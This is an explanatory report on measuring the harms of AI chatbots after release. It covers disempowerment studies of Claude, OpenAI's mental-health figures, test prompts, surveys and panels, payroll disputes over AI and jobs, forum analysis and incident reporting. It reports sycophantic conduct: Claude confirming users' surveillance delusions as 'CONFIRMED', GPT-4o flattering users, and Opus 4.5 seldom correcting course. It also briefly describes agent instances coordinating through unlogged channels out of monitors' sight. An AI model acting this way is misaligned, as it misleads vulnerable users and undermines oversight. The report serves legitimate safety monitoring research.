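Sharma and colleagues used screening, classification and clustering to estimate how often conversations with Claude risk weakening people's own judgement. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or they act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measures potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

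The study rates three kinds of distortion potential, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential covers conversations in which Claude might mislead someone about facts, for example by confirming a delusion. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user asks Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over personal decisions to Claude or sends messages Claude has written. The study also rates four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on Claude and treating Claude as an authority.

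The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the remaining conversations on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred.
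3. Opus wrote a structured summary of the relevant behaviour in each rated conversation.
4. Clio's clustering method grouped the summaries, and a language model described each group.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on the seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus matched these labels exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. To check the screening, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations. Haiku had excluded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

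These checks are too small to settle the base-rate problem. Even a perfect score on 50 harmless conversations would be compatible with a false-flag rate of almost 6%, and the study reports harms far rarer than that. The within-one-level score also counts a moderate case rated severe as a match. In the published results, moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, so rating a few moderate cases as severe would noticeably inflate the severe figure. All the test conversations also came from users who had chosen to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues advise against reading their figures as high-precision estimates.

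With those reservations, severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe value judgement distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion potential in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.076%, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

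The rate depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows 9.5% for relationships, with no explanation of the difference.) Software accounts for about 40% of conversations, so an influx of programmers would lower Claude's overall rate without making its relationship advice safer, and a monitor should track each topic separately.

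In one cluster of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or governments were watching them. Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", and they came back with more elaborate ones. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by outright fabrication. Users usually asked Claude for a verdict or a script, and they seldom objected to what they got.

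### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues call a distortion "actualised" when a transcript contains signs that the harm occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. In this sample, they found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised value judgement distortion.

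Opus searched about 7,200 moderate and severe cases of reality distortion and found signs of actual harm in about a tenth of them. Because the search included moderate cases, dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not show that most severe cases ended in harm.

The true rates are probably higher. Someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so, and someone who has adopted a delusion does not recognise it as one. The study examined single transcripts, so it could not follow people across conversations. The measured rates could also be too high, because the researchers checked the classifiers for actualised harm on only a handful of examples.

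### What users' ratings add

The researchers also ran the classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but it stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false.

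The result is good evidence that a company can't rely on users' ratings to detect this harm. It does not prove that people prefer to be misled, because a rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The result also weakens an inference from an earlier Clio study, in which Anthropic reported that people usually sounded more positive as coaching, counselling and companionship conversations went on. Anthropic took this to suggest that Claude did not reinforce negative patterns, but people may also sound more positive after Claude confirms a delusion.

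Rather than train only on raw thumbs ratings, companies often use a preference model, a program that learns from human judgements to score possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected those the model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. So this preference model did not favour them as strongly as the thumbs data would suggest, but training with it would be unlikely to remove them.

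In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to any model. The rise took several months, which a release alone would not explain. Conversations also shifted towards high-risk topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing personal problems.

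The people giving feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may also have changed. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, and 400 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models eliminate those 400 complaints, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the remaining 600, up from 5%.

### Comparing figures from different developers

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates for ChatGPT:

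| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.07% of them would be 560,000 people a week.

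The 0.07% for psychosis or mania and the 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential in Claude measure different things, although they are nearly equal. OpenAI counts people who may be ill, however well ChatGPT responds to them. Sharma and colleagues count conversations in which Claude's responses could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not that person is ill. The nearest equivalent in their study is severe user vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, but that category also covers crises such as abuse or homelessness.

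The unit of counting matters just as much. Suppose 10,000 users each have 20 conversations of 10 messages in a week. If 10 of them each show a warning sign in one message, a company could truthfully report a rate of 0.1% of users, 0.005% of conversations or 0.0005% of messages.

OpenAI's post gives no error rates for the classifiers behind its estimates. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as definitions and methods develop, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes new safeguards. Neither revises the prevalence figures.

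### Fixed test prompts

When a rate changes in real conversations, the system or its users may have changed. Engineers can measure the system's effect separately by sending the same test prompts to every version. For the invented assistant, they could write 1,000 messages from people who want to stop a medicine. If the messages resemble real ones, the old version should give about 80 harmful answers and the new version about 120. The company can learn this before releasing the update. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so engineers should send each prompt several times.

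Testing with fixed prompts doesn't measure how often people ask such questions. If twice as many users began asking about stopping their medicines, the harm would double but the test result would stay the same.

The result also depends on the kind of prompt engineers choose, as Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show. On single messages with a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. In conversations with several turns, Opus 4.1 scored 56% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. In a third test, the models had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, and the scores were 36% and 91%. The single-message test alone would not have revealed how poorly Opus 4.1 handled longer conversations. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives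 on Claude.ai, so the scores do not describe exactly what users encounter.

A newer model can do well on one test of a problem and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far better than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to continue older conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributed this to training that emphasised disagreement, sometimes to the point of annoying users.

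Tests made of hard prompts can also overstate how much an update improves ordinary use. OpenAI built a test from more than 1,000 mental-health conversations that were especially likely to produce bad responses. On this test, its update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92%, an 89% fall in failures. But OpenAI estimated that failures fell by only 65% in difficult mental-health conversations from real use.

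A test set, like any indicator used for monitoring, needs to be partly hidden from the people who build the system. The company should also add new prompts when reviewers or users report a harm that the existing prompts do not cover.

### Harm across conversations and instances

Some harms can't be seen in any single conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. For example, a user might describe a grudge against a neighbour on Monday and, in a new conversation on Thursday, ask how to tell when a house is empty. A reviewer who saw only the second conversation might assume the user was worried about burglars.

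OpenAI has tried to address this with safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that it keeps for a limited time and that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations. In OpenAI's tests of risks that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, which can affect how ChatGPT responds to that person in later conversations.

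Many copies of a system can also cause harm by acting together. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and a company may run thousands of copies, or instances, at once.

When instances of an agent act together, each session may contain only a small step that looks harmless. If 1,000 instances each sent 50 requests to the same small website, the site would receive 50,000 requests and might stop working. To detect this, the log must record which instances ran at the same time, for whom, which outside systems they contacted and what they shared with each other. An analyst can then count requests by destination and compare the total with its usual level, without judging any transcript. This works only for activity that the log captures. If instances can exchange messages through a channel that the company does not record, the analyst may see the requests without learning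 that the instances coordinated them.

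## Watching what happens to people

The hypothetical assistant's logs end when the user closes the window. To learn whether a user stopped a prescribed medicine and became ill, someone has to ask them, check pharmacy or hospital records, or notice what they say in public.

Researchers can put the same questions to a new sample of people each time (a repeated survey) or to the same people each time (a panel). Some recruit and follow only the users of one system. Employers, pharmacies, hospitals and schools keep administrative records for their own purposes. People also leave public traces, such as forum posts and podcasts. The table roughly compares these sources.

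| Source | Delay | Coverage | Cost | Non-users | Exposure to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated survey | Weeks | A whole country, apart from people who refuse | Very high if the effect is small | Included | Only what people remember and report |
| Panel | Months or years | Shrinks as people drop out | High per person, but needs fewer people | Included if recruited | Reported, or taken from logs with consent |
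| Study of one system's users | Weeks to a year | Volunteers | Moderate | Usually missing | Often known in detail |
| Administrative records | Days to years, depending on access | Everyone on the register | Low once access is arranged | Included | Rarely known |
| Public traces | Hours or days | People who post or speak in public | Low | Missing from a product's forum, present in general speech | Sometimes stated in a post, unknown in speech |

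### How many people a survey needs

Suppose that 10% of people often feel lonely, and a monitor wants to know whether an update to a chatbot has raised the figure to 11%. The monitor surveys one random sample before the update and another after it. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. Each sample then needs about

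n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.11. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 14,700 people per sample.

That calculation assumes that everyone uses the chatbot. If only a tenth of the population does, and loneliness among users rises from 10% to 11%, the national figure rises from 10% to 10.1%. The formula divides by the square of the difference, which is now a hundredth of what it was, so each sample needs about 1.4 million people. At a hypothetical price of $10 per interview, the two surveys would cost about $28 million instead of $295,000.

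Asking people whether they use the chatbot saves most of that money. A random sample of 147,000 would contain about 14,700 users, and the monitor could compare users before the update with users after it. But if the update attracts lonelier people to the chatbot, loneliness among users will rise even if nobody has become lonelier.

A panel avoids this problem and needs fewer people. Suppose that between two interviews 3.3% of users become lonely and 2.3% stop being lonely, which gives the same net rise of one point. Because most people's answers stay the same, random variation is much smaller, and interviewing about 4,400 users twice would be enough to detect the rise.

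### Keeping a panel together

The difficulty in following people over time is getting them to come back. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed 110 users of AI companions for only four weeks, and 76% stayed to the end. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, and 439 of them (37%) responded again about a year later. At that rate, a panel that needs 4,400 people at the second interview must start with about 12,000.

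Recruiting more people does not help if those who drop out differ from those who stay. In an invented example, the share of users with a serious problem rises from 10% to 15% over a year. In the second survey, 25% of users with the problem respond, compared with 40% of the others. The overall response rate is about 38%, close to the rate in the Character.AI study, and about 10% of respondents have the problem, so the survey would show no change. Researchers can check for such differences by comparing the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, but this would miss anyone who was well at the first survey, became ill and then stopped replying.

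Results about people who keep using a product need similar care. Among 331 people in Zhang and colleagues' panel who were still using chatbots a year later, the number whose own descriptions included companionship rose from 173 to 217. This comparison leaves out another 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI. It can show that companionship became more common among those who continued, but a company that wanted to know what happened to everyone who signed up would also need to count those who left.

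The study's main finding is that people who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links are weak. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being for each standard deviation more chatbot use.

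Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company. The pattern could also arise if people who lose touch with their friends turn to a chatbot. Although the surveys were a year apart, the analysis does not distinguish between these explanations, because its measures of chatbot use, time in company and well-being all come from the second survey, apart from an adjustment for earlier well-being and chatbot use. Earlier chatbot use had no significant direct association with later well-being. A third survey would let researchers check whether chatbot use rose before or after time with friends fell.

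### An experiment on chatbot use

Researchers can control part of the exposure themselves. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of roughly 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

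Across all the groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely and spending slightly less time socialising. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because nobody in the study went without a chatbot. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a product can show which version is worse, but not whether using any version is worse than using none.

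People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This finding is correlational because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the five-minute minimum. A bad month might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more. The link justifies investigating heavy use, but it is weak evidence that heavy use causes loneliness.

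The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious problem because it adjusts for daily use. For a given amount of daily use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people in the text groups, although the advantage faded among those who used the chatbot longest. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice. Comparing people with equal use therefore compares keener text users with less keen voice users, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the people being compared are alike. Comparing the groups as originally assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid this.

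The study also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The first measurement of emotional dependence came after a week of use, so the starting score includes any dependence that developed in the first few days.

### Administrative records

Records that cover everyone avoid the problem of people dropping out, but a small effect can still be impossible to see in them. Suppose the invented assistant operates in a country where 20 million people take long-term medicines and 200,000 of them stop collecting their prescriptions in an ordinary month. The update adds 400 harmful conversations a day, or 12,000 a month. If one in ten leads someone to stop, the monthly total rises to 201,200, an increase of 0.6%. A price rise, a shortage or a long public holiday could easily change the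 total by more than that. Pharmacy records are much more useful when analysts know which patients used the assistant.

Payroll records show the same strengths and weaknesses in the dispute over whether generative AI has reduced employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study this question using data from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

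Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. A decline appears only when workers are separated by age. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline isn't visible in the overall figures because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

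Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

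### The dispute over remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think much of the blame belongs to working from home, which makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning. The occupations that AI can help with are largely the ones people can do from home. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to working from home is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

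Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

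The timing also counts against a simple AI explanation. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that young people's relative employment in AI-exposed occupations was already falling after a pandemic boom. They reply that by November 2022 it had only returned to its 2018–2019 level, and has since fallen about 17 points below that, which the end of a temporary boom would not explain.

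Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result on remote work from Lambert and Schindler. In a version of their payroll sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure reduces this only to 15 points. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and define "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements and define it by role and work history.

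Google economists blamed rising interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the 18-point gap. Adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree halves the gap to 9 points. Something else may have hurt the job market for graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

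The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed young workers. It contains few small firms, and between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, compared with only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial firms but differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in the survey's weighting may explain some of the difference. The monthly Current Population Survey is faster, but it has too few young people in each occupation to give a clear result.

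There is good evidence that young people in exposed occupations have found it harder to get hired at the larger firms in the sample. It is still unclear how much of this AI has caused, and adding more payrolls of the same kind would not settle the question. Neither Lambert and Schindler nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues know which workers or employers used AI. Both teams infer exposure from a person's occupation, which also predicts education, remote work and much else. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work more directly, by checking which firms had advertised remote jobs, and found a similar decline in junior hiring, but they had no equally direct record of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match firms to records of AI adoption because ADP anonymizes the firms, but they did find steeper declines in the states where people use Claude most.

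### Forum posts

Forum users can bring up things that no researcher thought to ask about, whereas payroll analysts choose their outcome in advance. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Software found 128 recurring features in the posts, such as complaints about login problems or stories about role-playing games. The researchers removed the less useful features, and a language model then labelled each post with the remaining ones that applied.

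Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. This match is a little less striking than it seems because the method could place a change in trend only at one of twelve release dates listed by the researchers. Any change it found would have matched a release, though it could have been one of the other eleven.

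Dai and colleagues then ran a monitoring method on the old posts in date order, as if each day's posts had just arrived. It raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update that made the same model flatter users in April 2025, so the alert would have come about six months before the problem became widely known.

The test was easier than real monitoring because the researchers already knew to watch the topic of therapy. Expressions of gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, but probably no one in 2024 would have treated them as a warning. The method also depended on how well the software recognised the topic. With features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert about therapy.

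Posts about therapy can increase without an increase in harm. One in five posts about therapy told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with about one in fifty of all posts. To find out whether people were getting worse, a monitor would have to survey them or check health records.

Forum posts also don't measure how common a use is. People post about what seems new or upsetting, and posts about programming became rarer as programming with ChatGPT became routine. The forum's users are also probably younger and more often male than the public. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints on the forum involved emotional attachment or support. Yet Dai and colleagues cite OpenAI's own figures, in which companionship and social or emotional issues account for under 2% of messages. They take the contrast as some evidence that this use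 matters a great deal to the people concerned. A company that looked only at message counts would have underestimated the reaction.

The choice of forum also matters. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) covers 47 Reddit communities for people with particular health conditions, where users may describe chatbots while discussing an illness. Filtering 4.7 million posts left 5,126 about using AI for mental-health support, or roughly 1 in 900. That is enough to learn what people say, but a single community might have too few posts in a given week to show a trend. All these posts come from people who chose to write in public, whereas a complaints system would ask people for reports.

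### Changes in the words people use

Studies of ordinary speech can include people who have never posted about a chatbot, or even used one. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", in 824,634 podcast episodes. They used a classifier to select unscripted conversation, because a speaker reading from a script might be reading ChatGPT's words.

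Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than the synthetic control predicted 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts, it appeared slightly less often than predicted.

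Yakura and colleagues couldn't tell from the podcasts whether a given speaker had used ChatGPT, so they also ran an experiment. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked with an AI partner that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures with no AI present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This is strong evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot, at least for a few minutes, and it makes the explanation for the podcast trend more believable.

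Word use also shows how an indicator can stop working. The excess use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then disappeared. By the last months of the data, the word was about 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than the synthetic control predicted. By then many people recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels, so anyone who had chosen in 2023 to track only "delve" would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT's influence on speech had ended.

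Written text is easier to collect but harder to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 with news writing from 2023–2024. On average, words associated with AI became 15.1% more common, while matched ordinary words became 4.5% less common. Use of the AI-associated words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. These figures combine AI-generated text with changes in how people write, because a journalist who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot adds to the rise even if their own vocabulary hasn't changed.

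Samples of speech can be too small to show changes in the use of rare words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked for 34 AI-associated words in unscripted podcasts, using about 11 million words from before ChatGPT's release and about as many from after it. A word said once per million words would appear about 11 times in each half. If its true frequency rose by 50%, the count would rise to about 16 or 17, which could easily happen by chance. Most of the listed words that never appeared in the podcasts occur less than once per million words even in scientific abstracts.

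### Joining the two kinds of measurement

The payroll dispute could continue for years because nobody in it has a good record of who uses AI at work. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on AI adoption in the workplace. A Danish study is a partial model. Humlum and Vestergaard, whom Lambert and Schindler cite, linked surveys about AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They measured exposure using workers' own answers, which can show whether someone used AI but are a poor guide to which version they used or what output they received.

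The system's logs contain that detail. A company or an outside researcher could recruit a panel whose members agree to have their conversations linked to survey answers or health records, perhaps by donating copies of their chat histories. Suppose 20,000 users of the invented assistant join, and each has one conversation a day. At the rates in the previous section, the panel would have about 6,000 conversations a month about stopping a medicine, and the assistant would encourage stopping in 480 of them. Reviewers could read all 6,000 in about 300 hours. Suppose also that each conversation involves a different person, and that 20% of the people who weren't encouraged to stop their medicine stop collecting their prescriptions. If the rate is 26% among those who were encouraged, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference with one month of data, whereas the national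 pharmacy totals might never show it.

A difference of that size would still need careful interpretation. People whom the assistant encourages may already have been more determined to stop. Keeping a holdout group on the old version would help to address this. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who refuse, so the panel's figures should be compared periodically with a random survey. The panel should also include people who don't use the assistant. They should be asked about friends and relatives who do, since the assistant can influence them through those people.

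Both sets of measurements need the same dates. Dai and colleagues took their dates from OpenAI's public release notes, which list major releases but don't show when each user received an update. If a company releases an update to a tenth of its users each day, the panel's records should include the day each member got it. Otherwise, analysts comparing people before and after the update will put some of them in the wrong group, which will shrink the measured effect. Release dates also mark only the start of possible exposure. Lambert and Schindler doubt that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have affected hiring straight away, because employers needed time to adopt it.

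The monitoring specification should fix the indicators, comparison groups and method of calculation before anyone sees the results. With 20 independent indicators and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when nothing has. Keeping the method fixed also prevents confusion about trends. Early versions of the payroll study put the relative decline in young people's employment at 13%, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms, while the latest version gives 19% without that adjustment. Comparing the two headline figures would suggest that the gap had widened by six points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recalculated the earlier figure with the new method and got 15% for July 2025, which means the gap widened by four points.

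Survey questions sometimes have to change too. In their first survey, Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose one main reason for using chatbots. Many people had several, so the second survey asked them to rate each reason separately. The new question is better, but the researchers can't use its answers to tell directly whether companionship became a more common reason. Asking the same people both questions in the second survey would have let them measure the change with the old question and start a new baseline with the new one.

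## Collecting reports from the people affected

Like a public forum, a reporting system lets people raise issues that nobody thought to ask about, but investigators can also use it to request the details they need. Suppose a man tells the maker of the invented assistant that he stopped his blood-pressure tablets after talking to it and then had a stroke. His report alone proves little, since he may have decided to stop beforehand. Forty similar reports about the same version in one month would be a good reason to investigate.

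### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation, the "administrator", could collect such reports about one system, the "evaluated system", and analyse them together. The administrator may be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or a government agency. The "affected population" is everyone who may send a report, which can include users' relatives, or patients whose doctor uses the system.

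Under this definition, people report specific experiences, the administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings lead the administrator to act. Two American health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which meets the definition. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and investigate those. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

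AI incident databases collect news stories about any AI system. Analysts can count the stories by type, but they learn little from the counts about how one system behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, concern a particular system, but the company usually fixes each flaw separately and doesn't look for patterns. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, keeps a database of complaints but also deals with them individually, passing each one to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from insights in the database.

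Social media can combine complaints informally, as when users' posts about GPT-4o's flattery led OpenAI to withdraw the update. But a complaint is more likely to spread if many people recognise the problem and the example is funny or shocking. A tool that writes up doctors' appointments might record the wrong dosing interval for a medicine, which could be dangerous, but few people would share a screenshot of it. And if a harm is rare, the people who suffer it may never see each other's posts.

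Some serious problems attract attention but do not get a quick response. In spring 2025, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not publish its estimates of psychosis and mania among users until October. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than the many Twitter posts about ChatGPT's flattery, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

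### Designing a reporting system

Relatives of the invented assistant's users should be able to report harm, because someone who is seriously ill may be unable to. The administrator then has to match reports so that a patient and his daughter reporting the same illness count as one case. People would see a reporting button in the chat window during the conversation, before they had stopped their medicine or become ill. A follow-up message a month later, or a notice in pharmacies, would reach more of the people who were harmed.

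The form should ask what happened, when, and which version of the system was involved, and let people attach the conversation. It should also let them describe something that developed over weeks. If the administrator wants to compare groups, the form has to ask which groups people belong to. VAERS reports don't include race or ethnicity, so researchers can't use them to look for differences between ethnic groups. But each extra question may put some people off.

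Some reports will be mistaken or dishonest, and organised groups may submit reports in large numbers. Reviewers could check a random sample against transcripts, with the reporters' permission. Paying for confirmed reports would encourage more people to take part, but also give them a reason to invent cases. Publishing interim results may prompt people who recognise their own experience to come forward, but others may copy what they have read.

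The administrator also needs a comparison rate, because 40 reports could be many or few depending on how many people use the assistant. A company can divide the number of reports by its number of users or conversations, but an outsider often can't and has to compare the reports with those about other systems.

The more disruptive an action is, the stronger the evidence needed to trigger it should be. For example, 20 similar reports in a week might be enough to make reviewers read transcripts, while withdrawing an update might require them to confirm that the assistant had become more harmful. A company can take both steps itself, but it can also ignore the reports or keep the findings private. Outside projects can run out of money, and they have less control over what the company does. Mozilla, a non-profit, collected data from volunteers through a browser extension and found that YouTube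 had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos the volunteers regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Suppose 1,000 people send an outside group reports about the invented assistant, and 40 of them mention stopping a medicine. The group also has 10,000 reports about other assistants, and 100 of those mention the same thing. The proportional reporting ratio is

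(40 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

Drug-safety analysts use this ratio to choose which possible side effects to investigate. It divides by reports, not users, so a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the assistant is four times as dangerous. The ratio can also rise because other complaints disappear. If the company fixed a billing fault behind 600 of the 1,000 reports, the ratio would rise from 4 to 10.

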